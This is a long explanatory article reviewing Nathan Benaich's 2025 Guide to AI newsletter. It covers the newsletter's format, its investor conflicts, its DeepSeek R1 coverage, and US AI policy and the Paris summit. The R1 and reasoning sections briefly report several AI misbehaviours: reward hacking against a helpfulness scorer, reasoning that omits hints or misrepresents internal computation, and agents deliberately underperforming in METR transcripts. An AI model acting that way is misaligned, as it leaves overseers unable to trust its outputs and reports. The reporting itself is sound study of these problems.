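# Nathan Benaich's Guide to AI newsletter in 2025

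## What is Guide to AI, who writes it and what did it publish in 2025?

*Guide to AI* is a monthly newsletter on AI policy, industry, research and start-ups. The venture investor Nathan Benaich writes it, and his firm, Air Street Capital, publishes it. Nine issues appeared between 2 February and 30 November 2025. Benaich renamed the newsletter *State of AI* in the second half of the year. He calls it "editorialized", which is fair because he usually reports the news and judges it in the same paragraph, and often in the same sentence.

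Much of the 2025 coverage assumes the reader knows a few terms. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in many intermediate steps before it answers. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Export controls are US rules that limit which AI chips companies may sell to China and other countries. DeepSeek's R1, which took up much of the January issue, is an open-weight reasoning model from a lab in China, one of the countries the controls cover.

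### Benaich, Air Street and the annual report

Benaich's interest in AI began with a PhD in cancer research and computational biology, and he has invested in AI companies since 2013, as he recounts in *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026). He is the founder and general partner of Air Street Capital. According to his reference page for the *State of AI Report*, the firm invests between $500,000 and $10 million at a time in US and European companies, in sectors including industry-specific software, developer tools, biotech, security and defence.

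The firm publishes its writing on a site called Air Street Press. The site carries the newsletter, essays, notices of meet-ups, news of the companies Air Street has backed, and a series called "European Dynamism" on how to build institutions that reward entrepreneurs. Subscribers to the site therefore get the firm's own announcements as well as the newsletter. Benaich also sends the newsletter from a personal Substack page.

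The *State of AI Report* is a separate publication, a free slide deck that Benaich has published every year since 2018, with Ian Hogarth as co-author until 2022. The eighth edition, published on 9 October 2025, has more than 300 slides. In the launch essay, Air Street Press (2025) thanked three collaborators and 17 reviewers, including researchers from outside the firm, while an issue of the newsletter lists one or two names and no reviewers.

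Still, the newsletter and the report are linked. Benaich used the July issue to ask readers for data and case studies for the report, and later issues track the report's predictions. In the November issue, for instance, he marked one as correct after the start-up Reflection AI raised $2 billion to build open models in the US. The report's record is public, but Benaich grades it himself. Of 59 predictions from the 2018 to 2024 editions, he counts 31 as hits, 8 as partial hits and 20 as misses. Predictions about industry did best, at 75%, and those about geopolitics and about investment did worst, at 38% each. These scores are for the report, not the newsletter, but Benaich writes both, and the newsletter's January and March issues begin with geopolitics.

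It is unclear how many people read the newsletter. Benaich calls the annual report the "most widely read and trusted" of its kind, but that isn't a measurement of readership. The *State of AI Report*'s *About the State of AI* lists press citations from outlets such as The Economist and the Financial Times, which also concern the report. These citations are some evidence that journalists use Benaich's work, but they don't show anything about the monthly issues.

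### What an issue contains

The January issue, as first published (Air Street Press, 2025), is the most regular example of the format. It opens with the firm's own news, here a €25 million funding round for the robotics company Sereact, "with backing from Air Street". It then has sections on "The (geo)politics of AI", hardware and the big technology companies, followed by summaries of research papers, a list of funding rounds and a short list of exits (sales of start-ups or their flotation on a stock exchange). The March issue (Air Street Press, 2025) has the same structure, with added sections for new datasets and funding rumours.

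After that, the newsletter replaced its fixed headings with ones based on each month's themes. The April issue on Air Street Press goes from data centres to the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data, and has no politics section. In May, Benaich led with an essay on why biology would benefit from larger models. Politics returned in July, when Air Street Press (2025) ran long passages on copyright rulings, congressional hearings and Chinese regulation. The newsletter's month-by-month coverage of AI policy is therefore patchy, though its research and funding lists are much more consistent.

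The research summaries are the most neutral part of the newsletter. A typical entry gives the title, the institutions, the method, a few headline numbers and sometimes a caveat. In April, the newsletter summarized PaperBench, an OpenAI test of whether AI agents can replicate published machine-learning research. The test breaks 20 conference papers into 8,316 gradable tasks. The best agent scored 21.0%, while people with doctorates in the field reached 41.4% on a subset. The summary contains little opinion beyond a closing sentence on why the work matters.

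Elsewhere Benaich states his opinions plainly and in a chatty tone. In March he described US Vice President JD Vance's speech at the Paris AI summit as "punchy" and added, in brackets, "which I loved". In May he commented "Naughty, naughty" after reporting that Meta had submitted a specially tuned model to a public leaderboard.

The commentary can also make a substantive argument. In January, Benaich and his co-author, Alex Chalmers, doubted that Stargate, a joint venture to build $500 billion of infrastructure for OpenAI, could raise the money. They calculated that spending $500 billion over four years would require roughly $40 billion a year from each equity partner, and compared that with the size of SoftBank's Vision Funds and Oracle's tangible assets. The method is sensible and the doubt was reasonable, but the issue lists four equity partners, which would make each share about $31 billion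 a year. The $40 billion figure roughly fits three partners. The error is small and doesn't undermine the argument, but a reviewer might have caught it.

### The 2025 issues and the change of name

The January issue went out on 2 February, and others followed on 2 March, 6 April, 11 May, 8 June, 13 July and 3 August. After a gap of fourteen weeks, the November issue went out on 9 November and the December issue on 30 November. There is no February issue, but the March issue covers February. Benaich normally names an issue after the month in which he sends it; the December 2024 issue, for example, went out on 1 December. The January issue was an exception, named after the month it covered. An early list of posts, Air Street Press' *Sitemap* (2025), gives it as "January/February 2025".

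No monthly issue covered the events of August and September as they happened. Benaich posted in September about a reader survey and a partnership with NVIDIA, and in October about the annual report, which has to replace the newsletter as the source for those two months.

Chalmers co-signed the January issue, as he had those of November and December 2024. From March on, Benaich's *Guide to AI* archive lists Benaich alone. The "we" in the January issue, which includes the newsletter's first and longest discussion of DeepSeek's R1, therefore refers to Benaich and Chalmers, while the "I" in later issues refers to Benaich.

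The newsletter's name changed between 13 July, when the new issue was still titled "Your guide to AI: July 2025", and 9 November, when Air Street Press (2025) introduced the newsletter as "formerly known as Guide to AI". Air Street then retitled the older issues. In a later copy of Benaich's archive, the issues from April to July are all titled "State of AI", although the page header still reads "Guide to AI".

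The editing was uneven, and the remaining old wording shows that it took place. The May issue on Air Street Press has the new opening line, but a few paragraphs later Benaich addresses "Longtime readers of Guide to AI". The August issue has the new title, but the description attached to its page, Air Street Press' *State of AI* (2025), still contains the phrase "your guide to AI".

The January issue therefore exists in two versions. The first welcomes readers to "your guide to AI" and the second, also from Air Street Press (2025), to "the State of AI". The rest of the text is the same, so the choice of version doesn't affect any argument. Quotations from January come from the first version, and those from March, May and July come from the retitled ones. Because of the new name, a citation that gives only "State of AI 2025" is ambiguous, as it could mean the October report or any of nine newsletters.

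### Air Street's commercial interests

Benaich invests in the industry he writes about and says so in the newsletter. In the January issue, an asterisk marks "companies in which the authors hold shares", and it appears on 4 of the 16 funding rounds listed: Coram, ElevenLabs, Sereact and Synthesia. In March, the marked companies were ElevenLabs again, Lambda, Enveda and Fern Labs. The April, July, November and December issues have no asterisks or note, but Benaich still disclosed some stakes in the text. In November, he introduced Poolside, which was planning a large computing campus in Texas, as an "Air Street portfolio company". In the December issue, Air Street Press' *State of AI* (2025), he reported "significant participation from me at Air Street" in a $106 million round for the protein-design company Profluent.

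The asterisk appeared only in the funding lists, which is the weak point of the system. The January research section begins with a Profluent paper, which Benaich and Chalmers called "really exciting", and Profluent is the main example in the May essay on biology. Neither passage mentions an investment. Air Street Press had announced the same Profluent result in its own post in January, so the firm was probably already a shareholder. In July, Benaich called the driving videos of the British company Wayve "very impressive", while noting that Wayve had published no performance figures. Two months later he named Wayve among the companies he had backed. The praise may be deserved in each case, but readers of those passages could not tell that it came from an investor.

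The same issue arises in Benaich's writing on defence policy. In March he wrote of an "urgent need" for home-grown European defence companies. The April issue opened with congratulations to Polar Mist, a maritime start-up that Air Street had just helped to finance. The case for such companies has to be judged on its merits, but Air Street stood to gain if governments accepted it.

The most prominent tie is with NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips. On 18 September 2025 NVIDIA (2025) announced that it would invest £2 billion in British AI, and that the venture firms Accel, Air Street Capital, Balderton, Hoxton Ventures and Phoenix Court would "join" the investment. The £2 billion is NVIDIA's commitment, and the announcement gives no amount for any of the venture firms.

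Benaich's own wording is looser. The title of his post the next day, *Air Street Capital partners with NVIDIA on a £2B investment*, could suggest a joint fund, though the text describes the money as NVIDIA's "new £2B commitment". The November newsletter is vaguer still, referring to "Air Street's partnership with NVIDIA to supercharge the UK's AI ecosystem with £2B". The sum is about $2.7 billion, or 270 times Air Street's largest cheque of $10 million. Air Street was a partner in finding and backing companies, and at most a minor source of the capital.

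NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, named seven companies that he planned to back, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia to Invest in UK Firms Including Wayve, Revolut* (2025). Three of them, Wayve, PolyAI and Synthesia, are on Benaich's list of companies he had already invested in. NVIDIA's money would help those companies grow and raise the value of any shares that Benaich or his funds still held.

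The annual report appeared three weeks after the announcement. Benaich calls the report independent because no AI vendor or laboratory sponsors it. The joint investment programme is a business relationship with a company whose fortunes the report and the newsletter both assess, though it is not sponsorship. According to *The Year AI Went Industrial*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Benaich acknowledged conflicts of interest in connection with the report but did not specify them.

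The November issue mentions the partnership in its opening notices. The December issue does not, although its first section relies heavily on NVIDIA's results. Benaich cited quarterly revenue of $57.0 billion, up 62% from a year earlier, as evidence against an AI bubble, and argued that the company's growing inventories reflected demand rather than unsold chips. His enthusiasm for NVIDIA predates the deal, though. In the January issue, more than seven months before the announcement, he and Chalmers told investors that DeepSeek's success was no reason to think less of NVIDIA's shares.

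## What did it say about DeepSeek R1 and reasoning models?

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and later that month US technology shares tumbled as investors asked whether AI still needed so many expensive chips. In the January issue on Air Street Press, Benaich and Chalmers called this a "panic" and thought most of the commentary on it was poor. They saw R1 as continuing an existing trend.

### The January argument

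Benaich and Chalmers began with DeepSeek's record. The newsletter had covered DeepSeek since December 2023, when the lab released its first language model, DeepSeek 67B. They rated it above Meta's Llama 2 70B. In December 2024 they covered R1-Lite-Preview, an early reasoning model in the style of OpenAI's o1. Anyone who had followed these releases should have expected something like R1, though it could still have large effects.

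They then argued that cheaper AI would raise total demand for it. This is the Jevons paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. The paradox doesn't always hold. If a new model needs a tenth of the computation per task, total computation rises only if people run more than ten times as many tasks.

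The issue gives no estimate of how strongly demand for AI responds to price. In a comment under the post, a reader asked for "any evidence that there is latent demand", and why people assumed that demand for generative AI was as flexible as demand for coal in Jevons' time. The reader was right to ask, because although Benaich and Chalmers' claim that "faster and cheaper AI will lead to more use of AI" is very likely true, AI use can grow while the number of chips needed falls.

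From this they concluded that a view on whether NVIDIA was overvalued "probably shouldn't be affected by this news". They added that 91% of AI research papers use NVIDIA hardware. That figure shows how widely researchers used NVIDIA, but not how many chips companies would buy once each chip could do more. Elsewhere in the issue they reported that Huawei chips were helping to answer R1 users' queries, and may have been handling all of them. So even if total demand for chips rose, some of it could go to NVIDIA's rivals.

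On export controls, Benaich and Chalmers relied on Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. They recommended as "cool-headed" an interview in which he argued that the controls were working and that DeepSeek would rather have more top-end chips than fewer. That preference is hard to dispute. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek trained R1 on 512 H800s, a chip that NVIDIA had slowed down to comply with US rules. But a lab's wish for more chips shows only that the controls hinder it. The controls did not prevent DeepSeek from roughly matching o1, and Benaich and Chalmers never said what would count as success.

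In the December issue on Air Street Press, Benaich recalled that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called during "the DeepSeek moment" for a ban on exporting the best chips to China, and wrote that this cost NVIDIA billions in lost sales.

The January issue also covered a dispute over distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. OpenAI and its major investors suggested that DeepSeek had used the outputs of OpenAI's models, which would violate OpenAI's terms of service. Benaich and Chalmers replied that OpenAI had presented no evidence, and that its complaint was slightly disingenuous because it had not been fully open about its own training data. They thought the allegation, if true, would slightly weaken the claims about R1's efficiency, because R1's training would have relied partly on a far more expensive model.

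In a revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek's researchers write that they trained V3-Base, the model underneath R1, on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add any synthetic data. They add that some of those pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", so V3-Base may have learned from OpenAI's models indirectly. Any lab that crawls the web faces this problem, and it isn't evidence that DeepSeek systematically collected OpenAI's outputs. But this is DeepSeek's own account, so it doesn't rule that out either, and the newsletter was right to treat the charge as unproven.

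### How DeepSeek trained R1

The research section of the January issue has a longer and more technical account of R1. The central finding is that a language model can learn to reason through reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero, a precursor of R1, for good answers without first training it on worked examples.

For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers, and a program scored them by fixed rules. An accuracy reward depended on whether a maths answer matched the reference or whether code passed its tests. A format reward depended on whether the model put its reasoning between the required markers. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, then compared each answer with the others in its group:

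advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1 point each, while the other 12 score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, without specifying which method the model should use.

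R1-Zero started at 15.6% on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition for high-school students. Benaich and Chalmers reported that it reached 71% after about 8,500 training steps. The revised paper gives 77.9%, as does the version published in Nature, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The revised paper describes a run of 10,400 steps, so the newsletter's figure probably comes from an earlier version that covered less of the training.

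The newsletter also repeated DeepSeek's description of an "aha moment", when the model "spontaneously" learned to spend longer reconsidering its approach. In DeepSeek's example, R1-Zero interrupts its own algebra with "Wait, wait. Wait." and starts again. In the revised paper's count of such words, "wait" was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. But at about step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens (pieces of words), and its researchers attribute a jump in both accuracy and length to this change. "Spontaneously" is therefore too strong, because at least some of the late growth in thinking time came from a decision by the engineers.

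R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek built R1 in further stages. Guo and colleagues tested the model after each stage. The table shows the scores on AIME and on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model judges responses to general requests.

| Model | How DeepSeek produced it | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on V3-Base | 77.9% | 24.7% |
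| R1 Dev1 | Fine-tuning V3-Base on thousands of readable worked examples | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| R1 Dev3 | Fine-tuning V3-Base on about 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 | A second round of reinforcement learning, for reasoning, helpfulness and harmlessness | 79.8% | 87.6% |

The extra stages barely improved R1's mathematics but made it much more useful for everything else. The largest gain on general requests came in the last stage, in which DeepSeek used neural networks to score answers. The newsletter's statement that the reward system "is no longer a neural network" is therefore true of R1-Zero but not of R1 as a whole. DeepSeek had good reason to limit rewards from these networks to the final 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps. When it trained against the network that scored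 helpfulness, the model's reward rose while its performance on programming problems fell, which is a case of reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task well).

The newsletter's clearest mistake is about the 800,000 examples. Benaich and Chalmers wrote that they came "from other domains" and served to improve writing, role-playing and other general tasks. About 600,000 were actually for reasoning, mostly mathematics and code, and about 200,000 were for other tasks. DeepSeek generated the reasoning examples with Dev2, an earlier version of R1, kept those with correct answers, and used them to fine-tune V3-Base afresh. The final R1 therefore learned much of its reasoning from Dev2's output.

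DeepSeek used the same 800,000 examples to train six smaller models, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, built on models from Alibaba and Meta. The newsletter mentions these smaller models and a set of 800,000 samples, but does not make clear that DeepSeek trained the models on that set.

Benaich and Chalmers also reported that DeepSeek had tried Monte Carlo tree search without success. In this method, a program explores many possible continuations and estimates which are most promising. The number of possible continuations was enormous, limits on the search left the model stuck on mediocre solutions, and a network to judge partial answers was hard to train. DeepSeek's researchers make a similar point when they explain their choice of algorithm. They say a partial answer is a poor guide to the final one because a model that often revises its work may later contradict what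 it has written.

In the March issue on Air Street Press, Benaich blamed the market's reaction on people "misreading headlines because they don't read the actual research paper". The cost of R1 is easy to misread because the revised paper's figure of $294,000 excludes the training of V3-Base, the model R1 was built on. The figure covers R1-Zero, the fine-tuning data and R1, which together took 147,000 hours of chip time, priced at $2 an hour.

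### A different reading of R1

Benaich and Chalmers mostly treated R1 as news about efficiency, but its training method makes quite a strong case for also reading it as news about proliferation. Anyone could download R1, and the small models showed that others could transfer its skill by fine-tuning an existing model on its written solutions, which is much easier than repeating the reinforcement learning. Chip controls can limit how many large models a lab trains, but they do little to stop people from copying a public model.

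DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge in *DeepSeek-R1* that users can trick the model into producing dangerous content, such as plans for making explosives, and that better reasoning makes such plans more workable. They also warn that further fine-tuning could remove a public model's safeguards. They rate R1's safety as moderate on its own and better with a separate risk control system, but anyone running a private copy can leave that system out.

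The best reply is that labs can only copy a model that already exists. Benaich and Chalmers made this point about distillation, writing that "models must become big before they can become smaller". The labs with the most chips would then stay ahead of those copying them. That limits how far proliferation can go at any one time, but it doesn't help to control a capability that has already spread. The January issue has all the technical facts for this argument, and reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted a different open-source strategy. But its section on geopolitics discusses R1 only in terms of markets, efficiency and export controls.

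### Reasoning models after January

In the March issue, Benaich reported further evidence for reinforcement learning. OpenAI had built a version of o1 with hand-designed strategies for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, and it reached a gold-medal score under relaxed rules. Its o3 model then did better without those strategies. It had learned, for example, to check a solution against a slow brute-force version of the program. Benaich called this another case of the "Bitter Lesson", the argument that general methods with more computation eventually beat human-designed tricks.

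By contrast, the same issue reported that a model called LIMO scored 57.1% on AIME after training on just 817 carefully chosen examples, while earlier models that learned from examples had scored 6.5%. Benaich presented this as a reinforcement learning study titled *Less is More for RL Scaling*. He appears to have confused two papers, as the passage he quotes compares LIMO with models that learned from worked examples. The distinction matters because a model that needs only 817 examples probably had most of the ability already.

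Later issues included more evidence for this. In May, Air Street Press summarized a study in which Essential AI inserted deliberate errors into chains of reasoning and found that models could often correct them before any reinforcement learning. Adding the word "Wait," made them do so more often. In November, it covered work in which researchers from Oxford and Buenos Aires adjusted the internal activity of ordinary models on a small fraction of tokens, which closed much of the gap with reasoning models. Benaich concluded that the training that produces reasoning models teaches them "when to deploy pre-existing reasoning skills rather than creating new ones".

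The November view is quite different from January's account of "novel behaviors" that emerged during training, although Benaich didn't point out the change. DeepSeek's revised paper is closer to the November view. It says that V3-Base's training data already contained a large amount of reasoning, from which reinforcement learning could pick out what worked.

Benaich also covered evidence that more reasoning can be worse. In March he summarized a study of 4,018 runs by 19 models on software engineering tasks. Some models "overthought", reasoning internally when they should have tried something and looked at the result, and those that did this more performed worse. Running a task twice and keeping the attempt with less overthinking improved performance by nearly 30% and cut computing costs by 43%. The November issue covered a larger evaluation, with 21,730 runs across nine benchmarks, in which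 accuracy was often lower when reasoning effort was greater. These findings are mainly correlations, and harder tasks might cause both long reasoning and failure.

In January, Benaich and Chalmers summarized a test of whether a model's written reasoning shows what determined its answer. Truthful AI, a research group, added hints to questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer D. When a hint changed the answer, reasoning models mentioned the hint over 50% of the time in some cases, compared with under 15% for other models. This is a large improvement, but even in some of the better cases the reasoning could omit the hint almost half the time.

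In April, Air Street Press reported Anthropic's finding that a model's written reasoning can misrepresent its internal computation. Even so, written reasoning can be useful for oversight. The November issue described a dataset of 10,919 agent transcripts from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and noted that access to the written reasoning made it easier to detect agents that deliberately underperformed.

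Benaich did not discuss two further complications. DeepSeek had people and another model rewrite R1's early training examples in a conversational first-person style, which its researchers admit may lead users to trust the reasoning more than they should. In the March issue, Benaich also praised a model that reasons through internal calculations instead of words, calling the approach "promising" for its capability and efficiency, but such a model would leave less text to monitor.

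DeepSeek became less prominent during the year, while Chinese models in general became more so. In May Benaich described Alibaba's Qwen3 as a rival to R1, and in August Air Street Press reported that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 had overtaken DeepSeek as the most-voted open model on a popular leaderboard. In *State of AI Report 2025*, Benaich (2025) called 2025 "the year reasoning got real", with more useful reasoning models and stronger competition among open-weight ones. The report also predicted that a Chinese lab would top a global leaderboard within a year.

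Air Street Capital's annual report had predicted that an open-source model would surpass o1, and the firm counts R1 as fulfilling that forecast. This is a little generous, because DeepSeek's paper has scores for both models on ten benchmarks and each model leads on five. On AIME, R1 leads by 79.8% to 79.2%. "Matched" would be more accurate than "surpassed", and that was impressive enough for a model that anyone could download.

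Air Street Press concluded in *Air Street Capital*, its year-end review of 2025, that Chinese open-weight models had rapidly closed the performance gap. It also found that the largest labs had widened their lead in capability per dollar, the opposite of what investors had feared in January.

### Did cheaper AI raise demand?

Benaich first gave figures on demand in the March issue, reporting that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together made $246 billion in capital investments in 2024, up 63% from $151 billion in 2023. The companies spent nearly all of that money before R1 existed, so the increase is evidence that investment was already growing quickly, not that cheaper models made it grow.

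Through the autumn of 2025, R1 had not reduced demand for AI chips. The evidence looked mixed in April, when Benaich reported that Microsoft had cancelled or deferred more than 2 gigawatts of data-centre projects and that analysts at TD Cowen saw an "oversupply situation". By November Microsoft was warning of a capacity shortage, and its Azure cloud business had grown by about 40% in a year. Benaich put US data-centre investment for 2025 at about $350 billion. NVIDIA's data-centre revenue for the quarter to 26 October was $51.2 billion, up 66% from a year earlier. Individual figures need some care, since the August issue has Meta committing more than $105 billion for the year and the November issue has $70–72 billion, but the overall trend is clearly upward.

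It is harder to show that the Jevons paradox was the reason. The paradox concerns use, and companies were also buying chips to train larger models. According to the August issue, OpenAI was reportedly planning to spend $55 billion on training and $35 billion on inference between 2025 and 2027. Much of the training demand came from competition between labs, which might have happened even if prices had not fallen. Reasoning models also need more computation per answer because they generate so many tokens. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples averaged about 6,100 tokens for mathematics and 1,400 for general requests.

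Greater efficiency could also move work away from NVIDIA's data-centre chips. The December issue summarized a study from Stanford and Hazy Research of models that run on people's own devices. These models' accuracy per watt had risen 5.3-fold in two years, and they could answer 88.7% of simple chat and reasoning queries. Anthropic had also ordered at least a million of Google's AI chips. Total demand could therefore keep rising while NVIDIA's share of it fell.

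By November Benaich was also making a weaker claim about demand. He still rejected talk of an AI bubble, but added that even an "overbuild" would mostly lower costs and leave behind useful factories and power plants. That may be true for the economy, but a surplus of chips would hurt NVIDIA's shareholders, whom he and Chalmers had reassured in January.

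## How did it cover Trump's reversal of US AI policy and the Paris summit?

Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI within hours. In the January issue on Air Street Press, Benaich and Chalmers told readers to "pour one out" for the order, but they didn't expect the revocation to matter much. They wrote more about Trump's energy and chip policies, most of which they disliked.

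### What the orders did

Biden's order, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, gave federal agencies many tasks, on subjects from immigration to discrimination. Its main requirement for companies was that developers who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations tell the government about the training, their protections against theft of the model, and the results of their safety tests. The order did not give the government power to stop a release. No publicly known model had used that much computation when Biden signed it.

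On 23 January Trump signed a second order, which told officials to find and undo agency actions under Biden's order that conflicted with the new policy. That policy was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", as Friedler quotes it in *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025). The order also called for an action plan within 180 days. Benaich and Chalmers wrote that David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, was responsible for the plan. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #60* (2025), Sacks shared that responsibility with the president's science adviser and the national security adviser.

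The January issue called the change "a mild weakening of frontier AI oversight" and said its practical effect was unclear. "Mild" fairly describes the legal change, because Biden's order had required developers to submit reports, not to get permission. But the issue never explained that the order was also the only federal rule that required developers to share their safety results.

The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2025) was much harsher about Biden, arguing that his policy was hostile to start-ups and open source and by default handed AI to the big technology companies. The reporting rule is poor evidence for this, since hardly any start-up could afford to train a model above the threshold. Evans also observed that Trump's AI advisers came from Silicon Valley start-ups and venture firms, so it is not surprising that Benaich, a venture investor, liked parts of their policy.

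Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Some oversight continued, as the center still tested models under voluntary agreements with the labs.

### Energy, tariffs and chip factories

Benaich and Chalmers welcomed Trump's cuts to the rules that slowed data centres. They argued that opponents had used paperwork and lawsuits to delay projects that "obeyed every substantive environmental law". The law does separate procedure from substance, since the National Environmental Policy Act makes agencies study a project's effects but does not make them choose the least harmful option. But residents also learn from these studies what a project would do to their air and water, a benefit Benaich and Chalmers don't weigh.

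They were less happy that Trump had stopped new leasing of offshore areas for wind farms and frozen federal approvals for wind projects on land and at sea, "for reasons best understood by the new administration". This was a good criticism, because data centres need electricity as well as permits. The budget bill of July 2025 added to the problem. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* noted that it contained several provisions that would make data centres harder to power. In August Benaich reported record electricity prices but did not return to wind.

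Trump had also threatened tariffs of 25% to 100% on chips made in Taiwan. Benaich and Chalmers replied that US demand for chips is "relatively inelastic", meaning that companies would keep buying at higher prices, so Americans would bear much of the cost. They joked that the threat might be a "genius plan" to make TSMC, the Taiwanese company that produces most of the world's advanced chips, build more factories in the US. The outcome was closer to the joke than to the serious argument. On 3 March TSMC announced a further $100 billion for its Arizona site, though it had other reasons to expand, such as its American customers. In April Trump exempted semiconductors from his broad tariffs.

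By May, Benaich was much more positive. Air Street Press reported that NVIDIA had started producing its Blackwell chips at TSMC's Arizona plant, and that Huang planned to build $500 billion of AI servers in the US over four years. Benaich called it a "masterstroke" and listed avoiding tariffs among the motives.

The January issue also criticized Trump's position on the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories. Trump had suggested ending the subsidies, saying companies didn't need them. Benaich and Chalmers thought that he "hasn't been studying Intel's balance sheet". In August 2025, during the newsletter's autumn gap, the government instead turned $8.9 billion of support for Intel into a stake of about 10%, which fits their view that Intel needed the money.

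### Stargate and its missing money

The White House also hosted the launch of Stargate, although the government supplied none of the capital. Benaich and Chalmers doubted that the partners could raise the money. Each partner's share would have been about $31 billion a year, not $40 billion as Benaich and Chalmers wrote.

The partners were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. Perhaps Benaich and Chalmers didn't count OpenAI, which would use the infrastructure.

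Two of their comparisons also need correcting. They wrote that $40 billion a year exceeded the assets of both SoftBank Vision Funds combined, but the first fund alone raised nearly $100 billion, so the comparison makes sense only for a four-year total of $160 billion. They also wrote that paying $40 billion a year would use up Oracle's net tangible assets in under 18 months. At $31 billion a year, those assets could last up to 23 months.

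A bigger weakness is that the calculation has the partners paying for everything themselves, when large infrastructure projects usually borrow much of their money. If lenders provided 80%, for example, each partner would need about $6 billion a year, a large but not absurd amount. The November issue on Air Street Press reported that Oracle had issued $18 billion of bonds.

Plans for Stargate grew quickly in 2025. In August Air Street Press (2025) reported that OpenAI was building 4.5 gigawatts of capacity in the US with Oracle and planned a campus in Norway. OpenAI presented the campus as support for Norway's AI start-up scene, which Benaich was "not sure really exists". AI Policy Weekly described plans for a 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. In September OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced five more US sites, which they said brought the project to nearly 7 gigawatts and over $400 billion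 of planned investment.

These figures are for plans, not finished data centres. By November OpenAI had also promised to spend about $250 billion with Microsoft, and it then agreed to a $38 billion deal with Amazon, as Air Street Press reported in December. Its revenue in August was running at $12 billion a year. By the end of the year, the larger risk was that OpenAI would be unable to pay its bills. Benaich had questioned in the January issue whether SoftBank and Oracle could raise the money, but he did not return to that doubt when he reported the new commitments.

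### Paris

In the March issue on Air Street Press, Benaich gave the AI Action Summit a single paragraph. He wrote that Britain's 2023 summit had focused on safety, but this one was "reportedly more of a trade show". He praised Vance's speech and noted that "Team Safety" had been largely sidelined, both in the speech and at the conference.

The summit did resemble a trade show in that President Emmanuel Macron used it to promote €109 billion of investment in French AI. But governments also negotiated a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which covered access to the technology, its effects on jobs, its energy use and international governance. About 60 countries signed it, including China and India, while the US and the UK declined. The issue's politics section doesn't mention the declaration or the split over it, which was the summit's main diplomatic result.

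Britain's refusal to sign the declaration also does not fit neatly into a split between optimists and worriers. The UK government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on national security. Safety advocates had a similar complaint, whereas Vance objected to regulation itself.

Safety still got some attention. At the previous summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies had promised that by the Paris summit they would publish plans for managing severe risks. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in early February. The plans were voluntary and the companies chose their own thresholds, but they were probably more useful for safety than anything in the declaration.

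Benaich quoted the phrase "hand-wringing about safety" from Vance's speech, but the speech covered more than that. Vance argued that heavy regulation could kill a new industry just as it was taking off, and that people would lose its benefits in medicine, manufacturing and other fields. He also warned that established companies may ask for safety rules to keep out competitors. He wanted AI free from ideological bias, and said it would make workers more productive rather than replace them. He did not dismiss all safety concerns, but said governments should focus on the opportunity.

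There is a serious case for this, because early rules may deal with the wrong dangers and are hard to repeal. A large company can hire lawyers to comply with them more easily than a start-up can. Delaying a medicine also harms people, even though nobody can identify the patients it would have saved.

Amodei, by contrast, called the summit a "missed opportunity". In a statement published as it ended, he expected AI systems to be comparable to a new country full of highly intelligent people by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. He wanted governments to act more urgently to keep democracies in the lead, prevent misuse and dangerous autonomous behaviour, and prepare for economic disruption. He also expected AI to bring large benefits.

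Much of the disagreement is about timing. Governments can wait for evidence of harm before regulating if powerful systems are decades away, but if they are two years away, waiting could leave governments without trained inspectors, agreed tests or legal powers when the systems arrive. Amodei runs a company that gains from being seen as responsible, but Vance's point about self-interest doesn't show that Amodei's forecast is wrong. Benaich invited readers to imagine the reaction of safety advocates but didn't describe it.

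### Why Benaich wasn't worried

Air Street had set out its position shortly before the summit in *Vibe shifts*, a January 2025 essay from Air Street Press. The essay examines why the debate on AI safety had cooled since 2023, when prominent figures were calling for a pause in AI development.

One answer was that safety advocates had already achieved a lot. The UK had built a "genuinely world-leading" safety institute, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were submitting their strongest models to it or its US counterpart for testing before release. Another answer was that many frightening predictions had not come true. The essay calls the risk from AI-assisted biological weapons "more hypothetical than real" and describes AI agents as too brittle for the most sophisticated misuse. It also says many attacks in safety research worked only under contrived conditions.

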